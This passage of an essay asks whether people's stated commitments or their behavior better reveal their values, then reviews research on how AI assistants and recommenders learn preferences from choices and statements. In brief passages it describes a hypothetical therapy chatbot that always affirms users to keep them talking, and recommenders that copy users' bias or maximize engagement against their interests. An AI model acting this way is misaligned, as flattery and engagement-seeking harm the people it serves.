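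The calculation also assumes that the lapses are independent, so that if we knew whether Tom was committed, Monday's order wouldn't help us predict Tuesday's. Habit makes this false. In an extreme case, everyone either has a nine o'clock habit and orders every night, or doesn't have it and never orders. If 60 percent of committed people and 80 percent of uncommitted people have the habit, the nightly lapse rates are the same as before. But we learn from the first order that Tom has the habit, and later orders add no information, so the probability stays at 75 percent however many times he lapses. Real habits are less rigid, so the right answer for Tom after five lapses is probably between 49 and 75 percent.

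So lapses in different settings should count for more than lapses in one. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, distinguish two ways past behavior predicts future behavior. In a constant context, well-practiced behavior recurs because people start and control it automatically. Where the behavior is unfamiliar or the context unstable, conscious decisions matter more. Wood and colleagues also found that nonhabitual behavior followed people's intentions whether or not their circumstances had changed. If Tom also chooses cake at lunch, at his sister's house and on holiday, where nothing prompts the usual routine, we would learn more from those three choices than from another month of evenings at home.

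Lapses are also weaker evidence against a commitment when it is hard to keep. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that intentions predict health behavior less well among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal takes more time, money or skill than they have. Suppose Tom works late and the only place open nearby sells doughnuts, so that even committed people in his position lapse on 75 percent of nights. Five independent lapses would then lower the probability that he is committed only to 74 percent.

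By the same method, a single act of precommitment can outweigh several lapses. If 70 percent of committed people at some point do something like deleting the app, and only 20 percent of uncommitted people do, learning that Tom has done it multiplies the odds that he is committed by 3.5. That raises the probability from 49 percent back to 77 percent.

A real estimate for Tom would need data on Tom himself, which are hard to get. Jekauc and colleagues warn that a relationship across a group usually doesn't describe how one person's intentions and actions are related over time. Someone may exercise out of habit on days when he doesn't feel like it, and a late train may keep him from exercising on a day when he does. The lapse rate among committed people could be 60 percent while Tom's own rate, if he is committed, is 30 or 90 percent.

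### Words and reactions as predictors of health behavior

Premise 3 ranks reactions above avowals as evidence. It is attractive partly because what people say can seem to have little bearing on what they do. Psychologists have tested this many times by studying whether people who intend to exercise, eat better or drink less go on to do so. Conner and Norman combine six meta-analyses and find that intentions correlate at .42 with later behavior across 465 studies. In the 239 studies that controlled for past behavior, the figure was .22. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of .41. These are strong results by the standards of psychology, but many people still fail to act on their intentions. In a review that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 46 percent of people who intended to exercise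 did not do so.

A correlation between intention and behavior could arise because people report what they already do. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. If both follow a normal curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75 percent of the comparison group in intention but only about 64 percent in behavior.

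Conner and Norman report that later reviews mostly agree. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found 11 such experiments on physical activity, in which intentions rose by 0.45 and behavior by only 0.15. McDermott and colleagues (2016) reviewed 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, in which intentions rose by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41. Sheeran and colleagues (2016) reviewed 87 interventions that had improved explicit attitudes by 0.47 and found that behavior changed by 0.38.

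Not all of this change in behavior came from intentions. Webb and Sheeran found that behavior still shifted by 0.20 in 15 experiments that failed to change intentions. But experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, with a correlation of .57. So what people say they intend matters, but it isn't enough to determine what they do. Attempts to change scores on implicit measures have been less effective. They barely changed behavior in the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, though many of those studies concerned prejudice rather than health.

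Implicit measures do predict some health behavior. *Implicit cognition and substance use* (Rooke, Hine and Thorsteinsson, 2008) pooled 89 results from 19,930 people and found an average correlation of .31 between implicit measures and the use of legal and illegal drugs. The correlations were largest in studies of marijuana and in studies that used word association, where people say or write what comes to mind. *Explicit and Implicit Measures of Expectancy and Related Alcohol Cognitions* (Reich, Below and Goldman, 2010) found that implicit measures of what people associate with alcohol were only weakly related to self-reports, and that each predicted some drinking that the other did not.

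Most of these studies asked people to report how much they drank over the past weeks or months, according to *Self-control, implicit alcohol associations, and the (lack of) prediction of consumption*. But someone who drinks a lot will form strong associations with alcohol, so the drinking may explain the associations rather than the other way around. This study instead measured how much heavy-drinking students drank in a laboratory taste test, and their implicit associations did not predict the amount.

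The skeptic's case is weaker for exercise. Chevance, Bernard and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found that implicit attitudes to physical activity were only weakly related to how active people were. Intentions are considerably more strongly related to activity.

The most direct test of premise 3 would look at people whose implicit and explicit attitudes conflict. If their reactions are the better evidence, their statements should predict their behavior less well than other people's statements do. *Does the discrepancy between implicit and explicit attitudes moderate the relationships* examined this by following the activity of 340 students for three months. The gap between implicit and explicit attitudes did not affect how well explicit attitudes predicted activity. Students with a larger gap were less active, both at the start and a month later, so the conflict had some practical importance.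 But the gaps were generally small, so the study provides little evidence about people as divided as Tom.

Even if the results had been the opposite, the skeptic would still have more to prove. A good predictor of behavior is a good guide to values only if the behavior expresses them, and whether it does was the problem with premise 2. If a measure of craving perfectly predicted an alcoholic's drinking, he might still value sobriety more than anything else.

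### Jo, Jones and the charge of racism

Tom's lapses mostly involve appetite, which few people would treat as a belief, so racial bias is a stronger example for the skeptic. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, Keith Frankish describes Jo, who sincerely says that Black people are no less trustworthy than white people, but in many settings subtly adjusts her behavior as if they were less trustworthy. Frankish thinks that a belief often lies behind such behavior, because biased responses can change with argument and evidence, and vary in ways that fit the person's goals and other beliefs.

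Frankish then considers the possibility that all beliefs are unconscious. What we call conscious thoughts would be images, mostly of our own inner speech, and we would learn what we believe by interpreting ourselves. On this view, Jo says that Black people are trustworthy because of some other belief, perhaps that social norms require her to say it. She hears herself say it, concludes that she believes it, and is sincerely offended if anyone doubts her. This is about the best defense premises 2 and 3 could have, because Jo's behavior comes from her belief about Black people while her avowal comes from a belief about what people are supposed to say.

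The defense depends on a disputed theory of the mind, and Frankish claims only that there is a good chance the theory is right. He doesn't draw the skeptic's conclusion. When Jo considers the evidence and tells herself that Black people are no less trustworthy, she may fail to acquire that belief, but she undertakes to uphold the view and act on it, which Frankish calls making a truth commitment. She believes she has made this commitment, and if she also wants to keep her commitments, she has a motive to act fairly.

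Suppose Jo needs a builder. Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is Black, both come highly recommended. She wants the more trustworthy one and believes Black people are less trustworthy, which inclines her toward Peter. But her commitment inclines her to decide impartially, for example by tossing a coin. According to Frankish, she will toss the coin only if her desire to keep the commitment is stronger than her desire for the more trustworthy builder. He identifies such commitments with principles, and the desire to keep them with willpower.

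So Jo's reactions don't show that she lacks a commitment, even if they reveal her beliefs better than her words do. She may have a commitment that her reactions override. The same could be true of Maya, whose instruction to her assistant stated a principle.

Frankish predicts that people like Jo will show less bias after reminders of their reasons for the commitment, or of the importance of integrity and self-discipline, and more bias if someone encourages them to trust their gut. Reminding people of their reasons is a weak test, because a person who fully believed in equality and merely had a bad habit would probably also show less bias afterward. A general appeal to integrity, with no mention of race, would be more informative. If it reduced bias mainly in people who had made the commitment, that would suggest that the desire to keep commitments is partly responsible for the reduction.

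In *Am I a racist?*, Neil Levy asks whether people like this are racists, including himself, since his own IAT score shows a moderate bias. He considers three accounts of racism and reaches nearly the same answer under each: a resounding "no" because of his explicit attitudes, and a weak, tentative "yes" because of his implicit ones.

He argues that if racism consists in beliefs, implicit attitudes don't count as racism, because they respond too poorly to evidence to be beliefs. In one experiment he cites, Gregg, Seibt and Banaji told people about two invented groups, one that behaved well and one that behaved badly. They then said there had been a mistake and the groups should be swapped. People's explicit attitudes reversed, but their implicit ones did not.

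Even if racism consists in behavior, explicit attitudes strongly influence how people with an implicit bias behave. In the American presidential election of 2008, voters who were high in implicit prejudice but low in explicit prejudice tended to stay home or vote for a minor party. Those who were high in both tended to vote for John McCain over Barack Obama. Levy adds that explicit attitudes predict discrimination much better than implicit ones. The meta-analyses he relies on don't clearly support this for race, but the later joint study by Axt and colleagues did.

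If racism consists in feelings, the feelings that matter are broad and hostile, such as hatred or a wish to dominate. The reactions psychologists detect are mild forms of anxiety or disgust. Levy points out that he can feel anxious around someone and still wish that person well, which would be much harder if he hated them.

On Levy's view, then, contrary reactions qualify an avowal without canceling it. That seems a better model than the skeptic's, which allows only a yes or a no, but it fits Maya less well. Levy asks what people are in virtue of attitudes that a test detects, and he remarks that if racism consists in behavior, the simplest way to assess someone is to measure the behavior. Maya's file drawer is direct evidence of her behavior. Levy also says that a full judgment of someone's character depends on whether the person has taken steps to change the bias or stop it from having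 effects.

Levy stipulates that the person he discusses is a sincere egalitarian. Reis-Dennis and Yao doubt that researchers have found such people in the laboratory, and they quote Levy among the philosophers who assume they have. To show that a quick reaction conflicts with someone's explicit attitudes, researchers have to find out what those attitudes are, and their usual methods are crude. In many studies, they ask only how warmly people feel toward each group or which group they prefer.

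Reis-Dennis and Yao imagine Jones, who believes that God made white people superior and gave them a duty to help everyone else. When asked how warmly he feels toward each race, Jones reflects that all are God's creatures and gives both ten out of ten. A psychologist would record him as an egalitarian with an implicit bias, though he would have explained his racism to anyone who asked the right question. Better questionnaires exist, but researchers usually add up the answers, so a person with a low total may still strongly agree that Black people shouldn't push themselves where they aren't wanted. That one belief could explain his quick associations. His surprise at his result doesn't prove anything either, because he may be surprised that he couldn't do a simple sorting task, or he may have a mistaken idea of what equality requires.

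Suppose someone questions Maya properly, and she says that race must not affect the ratings but also that Black applicants tend to need closer supervision. Her low ratings would then conflict with her first statement but fit her second. Premise 3 of the skeptic's argument would not apply, because we would have learned about her bias by asking her. But her position would be worse than it looked, and calling the bias "implicit" would describe her too favorably.

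How often this happens is an open question. Reis-Dennis and Yao argue that the research hasn't ruled out explicit prejudice, but that doesn't show that it is present. The experiment with invented groups counts against their argument to some extent. Participants couldn't have held an old, unreported prejudice about groups invented that day, yet their quick responses still differed from their explicit attitudes. So the two can diverge, though it doesn't follow that they do when people sort faces by race. In support of Reis-Dennis and Yao, indirect measures added very little to the questionnaires in the study by Axt and colleagues, as one would expect if careful questions bring out most of what quick reactions express.

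### Avowals that change nothing

The skeptic is right that some avowals should count as defeated, and Frankish's account suggests that these are the ones made without any desire to keep the commitment. A commitment affects what Jo does only through her desire to keep it. If a stronger desire outweighs that one, it still exists and will usually show in her behavior. She may hesitate, decide fairly when less is at stake, or work out a way to do better with the next builder.

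Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, name four features of a strong intention. It predicts behavior, lasts over time, resists attempts to change it, and affects how the person takes in information. Tom's resolution could lack the first feature and still have the others. He may have held it for two years, despite his brother's teasing, and he may read every article about diabetes he comes across. His resolution would then still be a commitment, even though he carries it out badly.

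An avowal stops counting as a commitment if the person knows about her lapses and could do something about them, but the avowal makes no difference to her plans, efforts or regrets. Until someone compares the files, Maya's lack of regret is no evidence about her commitment, because she doesn't know there is anything to regret. Someone as depressed as Barak, who stopped responding to his partner's needs, may be unable to plan or regret anything, so his inaction is weak evidence about what he is committed to. This standard is less demanding than Schwitzgebel's, since he wants people to live by what they profess before they claim to believe it.

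Suppose Tom looks through his 260 orders from the past year and shrugs. His assistant offers to hide the dessert menu, and he declines, though he has no other plan. On holiday, away from the sofa and the app, he orders the same things. He still says with complete sincerity that he is committed to eating less sugar, but by then he only believes that it would be good for him. Another man with the same 260 orders may have deleted the app twice, asked his wife to stop buying ice cream, and halved his orders for most of March before they crept up again. He is committed but failing. Tom's failure to respond to lapses he knows about defeats his avowal. The number of lapses can't be what defeats it, because the other man has just as many and is still committed.

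A man who is miserable about his sugary orders every morning but never does anything about them is harder to classify. His regret suggests that he cares about his health, but a commitment involves some readiness to act, and he shows none. He seems to value eating less sugar without having committed himself to it, unless he tried for years and gave up because nothing worked.

The same standard applies to Maya once she has seen the files. If she approves the next batch without checking it again, and doesn't take up an offer to remove the names, her instruction to the assistant no longer expresses a commitment, although the applicants would still be entitled to fair ratings. If she has the names removed and her ratings are still somewhat uneven six months later, perhaps because she can guess race from schools and addresses, she has reason to look for a better procedure, but there is little reason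 to doubt that she meant what she said.

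## What AI systems learn from choices and from statements

Maya's employer has to pull her files together to find the gap in her ratings, and Tom has to scroll back through a year of receipts to count his orders. An AI assistant that helps with the ratings or places the orders may already have the whole record, along with everything Maya or Tom has told it about what they want, so it could compare their words with their conduct more easily than most people can. But the conduct in its records differs from what psychologists measure.

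A chat assistant receives requests, drafts and corrections. A recommender, the software that picks what a shop or video app shows next, logs purchases, clicks and viewing times. Neither compares how fast Maya sorts faces under two pairings, so neither measures her implicit attitudes. A log entry could come from a deliberate choice, a habit or an automatic first impression, and many entries probably come from a mixture. Even typed words are often conduct. When Tom writes "find me a doughnut place that's open", he is making a request, which is hardly an avowal.

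The mixture depends on what the system records. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast reactions are more frequent than reflective judgments and more consistent across people. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict clicks will mostly learn about fast reactions. Consistent with this argument, Agan, Davenport and colleagues, in *Automating Automaticity*, found that Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which learns from how people respond to friends' posts, was less likely to show white users the posts of their Black friends. The algorithm that suggests new friends had no detectable bias of this kind. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, users said they behaved more automatically when scrolling through posts than when looking through potential friends. The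 two algorithms may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that automatic behavior caused the bias. If it did, an assistant that learned from Maya's quick first-pass scores would pick up more of her bias than one that learned from shortlists she had argued over with colleagues.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices and statements directly. They had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times, with real money at stake. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, mostly because the lotteries were worth about the same on average. The other six tested for a kind of inconsistency named after the economist Maurice Allais. People who prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one often switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by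 four, to 25 and 20 percent. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, their preference should stay the same.

The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look at their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these new choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from only the written instructions.

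The agent given the choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent given the prompt was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so the choices added nine percentage points and the prompt six. Over 13 decisions, the agent with the choices got about 0.4 more right per person than the agent with the prompt. Two past choices from the hard pairs or the Allais pairs were enough to match the prompt. With two choices from the easy pairs, the agent reached only 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way.

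Ellis and Huang think the prompts did worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. The average prompt was 239 characters long. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, it averaged 1,546 characters, and an agent that used it was right 73 percent of the time. So words can convey nearly all the useful information. However, a description that an AI derives from someone's choices summarizes their conduct, and the person never avowed it.

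Choices gave better predictions for 46 percent of people and prompts did for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. People were also poor at telling which worked better for them. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

The two agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the new choices. Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the choices and the prompt to see which it would follow in these cases. Claude followed the prompt in 67 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its own set of conflicts. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation.

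Each pair has two lotteries, so whenever the agents disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 25 percent of choices, and the agent with past choices was ahead by three points overall. It must therefore have been right, and the prompt agent wrong, on about 14 percent of all choices, with the reverse true on about 11 percent. This means the prompt agent was right in only about 44 percent of the disagreements, which is how often Claude should have sided with it if Claude's only aim was to predict. Claude sided with it in 67 percent of them, so it must have followed a mistaken prediction in at least 23 percent.

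### What a correct prediction shows

Ellis and Huang count the agent as right when it predicts a person's second set of choices. An agent that has seen someone's quirks has an advantage in predicting choices that show the same quirks, so the experiment can't show whether choices or statements better reflect what people value.

Suppose a participant writes "always go for the highest average payout", then breaks that rule in the Allais pairs. An agent that follows the rule loses accuracy points, even if she would be embarrassed by her choices and wish she had followed it too. Each Allais-type inconsistency in a person's first set of choices was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the prompt agent's accuracy, but only 2.6 in the other agent's. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe. The figures fit equally well with these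 people having described a rule they wanted to follow but didn't. Researchers could test these explanations by showing people their inconsistent choices and asking whether they would like to change them.

The limit is more serious for Tom and Maya. Tom's 260 dessert orders are probably a better guide to his next order than his resolution is, but no one disputed that. Maya's past ratings may well predict her next ones better than her instruction does. If developers scored an assistant on such predictions, it would do well by copying the bias she asked it to keep out. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes their words differ from their choices. Few people are ashamed of how they choose between lotteries, so it was fairly safe to assume that people in Ellis and Huang's experiment wanted what they chose.

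A system can also learn more from some statements than from others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues used a measurable feature of the text to represent each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality did not give noticeably higher ratings for the matching feature. But they did give relatively higher ratings to models that *other* participants had found strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore related to their ratings, but a computer could not easily detect this by counting words.

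More concrete statements did better. Longer responses generally got higher ratings, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. However, personal information improved predictions of which responses a person would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 from a better model of what people in general like. These ratings are considered judgments, so they are closer to avowals than clicks are, but the study still measures how well some of people's responses predict their other responses. The result for concrete statements suggests that "no desserts after eight on weekdays" would be a more useful instruction for Tom's assistant than "I care about my health".

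### Two selves and one session

Economists and computer scientists have tried to describe mathematically how a person's choices can differ from what she wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

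Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, which they call system 1 and system 2. Imagine Tom watching short videos. Each video has an impulsive utility, which is its immediate pull on him. If this is positive, he goes on to the next video without considering whether to stop. It also has a reflective utility, which is what the video is worth to the side of him that thinks ahead, minus what he could have gained by doing something else. The model needs four quantities:

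- *v*, the average value of a video to his reflective side while he is still interested,
- *W*, the value of what he would otherwise be doing,
- *q*, the chance after each video that his reflective side wants another,
- *p*, the chance that a video has enough pull to keep him watching regardless.

His reflective side is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, impulse keeps him watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs him *W* and gives him nothing. So

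expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected reflective utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its videos.

| Videos | *p* | *q* | Session length | Reflective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
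| As hard to stop as he will put up with | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from five videos to six. One leaves Tom better off by his own reflective standard and the other leaves him worse off, but a platform that records only session length can't tell which is which. If it keeps raising *p* to get longer sessions, it eventually reaches a point where Tom gets nothing out of watching. If it raises *p* further, he stops opening the app, because in this model the reflective side decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly. The platform in the model is trying only to make users happy, so the harm comes entirely from inferring what they want from their behavior.

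Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is reasonable for potato chips, but nothing in the model supports it. By that standard, Huckleberry Finn's impulse to protect Jim would count as system 1 interfering with what he really wants. Someone who thinks Tom's love of dessert is more his own than his January resolution could use the same equations to conclude that a platform should serve system 1.

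Engagement and benefit can diverge even when people have one consistent set of preferences, so a gap between them doesn't show that people have two selves. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have such preferences and always choose the best item on offer. Most of these users prefer popular items, while a few would benefit far more from niche ones. If those few are rare enough, a platform maximizes engagement by never showing anyone a niche item. In one of the paper's calculations, a policy that tried out niche items on everyone raised users' total benefit by 53 percent and lowered engagement by only 0.12 percent. So if Tom is dissatisfied with what an app shows him, he may be giving in to temptation, or the app may never have shown him anything he would like better.

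Other models are designed to recover what the user wants on reflection. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value, which is how much it benefits the user, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. In their model, people choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. People's ratings are also a weighted average, but with more weight on enrichment than in their choices.

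Suppose that, for Tom, a fruit salad has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a slice of cake has 3 and 9. If he gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6 when he orders, the salad scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and the cake 6.6, so he orders the cake. If he gives enrichment 0.8 and temptation 0.2 when he writes a review, the salad scores 6.8 and the cake 4.2, so he rates the salad higher. An app that had both sets of weights could combine his orders and reviews to work out how enriching and tempting each dish is for him.

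Anwar and colleagues add that recommending only enriching items can fail. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. If Tom's app offers him only fruit salad, he may order cake elsewhere. They therefore propose recommending whatever leads the user to *consume* the most enrichment, given what else is available to him.

Their method depends on the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment better than choices do. They defend it by arguing that rating something usually takes more thought than choosing it. This is plausible, but Tom might also praise the salad because he likes to think of himself as someone who enjoys salad. Because the method starts from the view that considered statements deserve more trust, its results can't be evidence for that view.

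Users can also change their behavior to influence what the system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose reflective side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side decides for how long. For example, a woman may want calm music while she works but also love a singer whose songs distract her. If she plays those songs, her music app will offer more of them, but if she skips them, it may eventually learn to play calm music.

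If a calm song is worth 10 to her at work and one by the singer is worth 8, she loses 8 now by skipping the singer's song and gains 2 on every later song, so she needs four later songs to break even. Shirali shows that when other listeners' tastes push the app toward the singer, she will skip only if she looks more than five songs ahead, counting the present one. The general threshold is *b*/(*b* − *a*), where *b* is the value of the better item and *a* is the value of the tempting one. The threshold rises as the two values get closer. If the singer's songs were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten songs ahead. A button that lets her signal disinterest with only a small loss of value lowers the threshold. If she loses 1 by pressing it, and the singer's songs hold her twice as long as calm ones, the threshold falls from 5 songs to 3.5.

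Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. For example, a therapy chatbot that always affirms what people say may keep them talking while delaying their progress. The music example also complicates the usual contrast between words and behavior, because when the woman skips a song she would have enjoyed, she is signaling to the app a preference that comes from her reflective side.

### Inferring motives from a screen

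In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives from ordinary computer use. For example, a student might have a chatbot do her programming homework. A system that goes only by what she does would offer to do more of the work for her. But if she also reads about computer science research and her calendar is too full, she may want to learn the subject and not have time.

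One system takes screenshots of everything a person does on a computer. Language models turn these into factual observations, group observations that recur or conflict, and suggest a motive behind each group. One observation can support several motives. The system then repeats the process on each day's conclusions to find motives that hold across days.

In the first evaluation, nine people who had recorded their screens for at least four days gave 174 ratings to statements about themselves, some from this method and some from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person is, compared with −0.37 for the old ones. They scored somewhat lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but with only nine people, a real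 loss of accuracy is quite possible.

In the second evaluation, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their tasks. Half of the proposals drew on inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. People rated the motive-based proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), but found both kinds equally useful in the moment (4.87). For a student writing a long report, the agent using motives proposed splitting the work into small steps with breaks, because she switched between apps when she felt unsure, while the agent using only task facts proposed an outline.

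One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about her, but people also recognize themselves in horoscopes. One conclusion counted as accurate said that a participant pursued many commitments without a single clear focus, which is true of many students. A good check would be to show people conclusions drawn from a stranger's screen and see whether they rate those as less accurate.

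The software also made mistakes relevant to judging values. It detected that one man's evenings cooking with friends competed with his research, and flagged this as a problem. He agreed that they competed but did not see this as a problem. People make a similar mistake when they assume that whatever they approve of is part of someone else's true self. Another participant found that the software's conclusions described who she was during spring break, when it had been monitoring her.

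Ellis and Huang tested what people said against what they later chose, whereas Zhao and colleagues used people's own ratings to test software's conclusions about them. If Tom gave a low rating to his assistant's conclusion that he doesn't much care about his health, the conclusion could be false, or he could have disliked hearing it. The software also drew on people's statements, because the screenshots included whatever they typed. For example, someone who tells a chatbot that its draft of her paper is too pretentious is stating a preference.

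### What a site blocker shows

Étienne Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders can't infer from behavioral data what people want on reflection. Brown calls these wants second-order preferences, borrowing Harry Frankfurt's idea of desires about one's own desires. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and spends twelve seconds on the next. The log is the same whether he liked the second video and wants more, hated it, or wasn't watching because his wife was talking to him. It is also the same if the video caught his eye but he has no preference, or would rather see the first kind of video or some third kind.

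Tom's orders could come from a man who wants sweets and is good at getting them, or from a man who wants to avoid sweets and is bad at it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that, in general, preferring the simplest explanation does not settle such cases.

Brown's argument works for twelve seconds of viewing, but people also act to control their own later behavior. A woman who installs a program that blocks her favorite video site until six in the evening is precommitting, as Tom would be if he deleted the delivery app. Brown himself cites an experiment on precommitment, reported in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022), in which people received a phone function for limiting their own future use of each app. According to the Hamilton Project's brief on the experiment, *Digital addiction* (2026), there were 1,933 participants,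 and they usually could not override a limit at once. Brown reports that nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that actually restricted them and kept using them to the final weeks. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

Allcott and colleagues concluded from this that people have self-control problems, and they based that conclusion mainly on what people did. They also paid people to use social media less for a while, and they estimate from this treatment and the limits together that digital addiction drives about a third of social media use. Brown's claim is therefore too strong if "behavioral data" includes everything a person does. It is much more plausible for the data that most recommenders rely on, such as clicks, likes and viewing time.

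If people who dislike their habit of watching flashy videos watch them just as often as people who are content with it, we can't tell from their watching which group someone belongs to. Installing a blocker is evidence that someone dislikes the habit, because people who dislike it are more likely to install one. Other behavior can also be evidence of what people value. Anwar and colleagues mention research that uses "show me less of this" buttons and return visits in this way.

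A site blocker is still open to interpretation. The woman may have an exam on Friday and no objection to watching videos in general. Her employer may require the blocker. Or she may want more sleep and have no view about her desire to watch, in which case she has two competing desires but no second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. If she removes the blocker after two days, she may have given in, or she may have decided she had been too strict with herself. Later behavior would rule out some of these explanations. For example, if she puts the blocker back every Sunday evening for a year, the exam can't be the reason. But a system that needs an answer this week would learn more by asking her why she installed it.

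## Whether an assistant should follow avowals or behavior

An assistant often has to act before anyone has explained anything. When Tom types "order me the chocolate cake" at nine in the evening, his assistant has a January resolution, a year of receipts and a request that is four seconds old. Its developers could have built it to follow any of four policies:

- do what the user avows,
- do what the user's behavior suggests,
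- do what the user would endorse on reflection,
- take aims from the user's avowals, and use behavior to predict what will get in the way.

Whether an assistant follows avowals or behavior usually makes no difference. If a woman says she likes window seats and always books them, every policy gets her a window seat. The policies give different results only when a person's words and conduct conflict, and each policy gives the wrong result in some of those cases.

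### Following words and following conduct

The case for following avowals is that they can be instructions, whether or not they are good evidence of anything. When Maya writes that race must not affect the ratings, she is telling a helper what to do. An employee given the same instruction would carry it out without first checking whether she lives up to it. Following her avowals also leaves her in control, because she can correct a misunderstanding with a sentence. An assistant that followed her behavior would help her rate fairly only once she already did so on her own.

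Taken strictly, though, the policy awkwardly requires the assistant to refuse Tom cake, even on his birthday, because his resolution is an avowal and his order is only a request. But if the assistant always follows his latest message, his resolution has no effect.

Behavior shows many preferences that people never think to mention. Tom's receipts show that he avoids coriander and rarely eats before seven, and it would be tiresome to make him write this down. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did. But an assistant also affects the behavior it learns from. Suppose Tom orders dessert on 50 percent of evenings when the app opens with main courses and on 70 percent when it opens with desserts. An assistant that detects his taste for dessert will open with desserts, and then record a rise to 70 percent that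 it caused. An assistant that followed Maya's behavior would also copy her bias.

### The moment of looking back

People can speak thoughtlessly and act out of habit, so an assistant might instead go by what a person would endorse after thinking it over. This policy can correct both kinds of mistake. For example, it would excuse Tom from his resolution on his birthday without dropping the resolution.

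Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into a formal condition on AI systems. They model a person and an AI system over a series of time steps from 0 to *T*. Each step has a state of the world, the person's preferences θ and beliefs, the system's action, and the way the system presents things. The whole sequence is a trajectory, τ. A function D measures how dissatisfied the person would be with the trajectory, judged by the preferences she has at the end, θ_T. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. The system may use a policy only if

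D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers tolerate. Within this limit and several others, the system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it.

The result depends heavily on when *T* is. The following scores for Tom's dissatisfaction, from 0 to 1, are invented:

| When Tom looks back | The assistant ordered the cake | The assistant refused |
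|---|---|---|
| 9:30 that evening | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7:00 the next morning | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year later | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a tolerance of 0.3, the assistant must order the cake if Tom looks back on the choice that evening, but must refuse if he looks back the next morning. If he looks back a year later, he will have forgotten this cake and either choice would be acceptable, although he may mind very much about the other 259 orders.

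Kanwal and Tran use a single end point for simplicity, but mention that designers could require endorsement over a period or discount later regret. Averaging the three rows gives 0.23 for ordering and 0.33 for refusing, so ordering would pass and refusing would fail. But weighting the evening and the morning equally is also a decision about which Tom to listen to. The later Tom isn't necessarily wiser, because at seven in the morning he isn't hungry and may underestimate how hard it would have been to go without.

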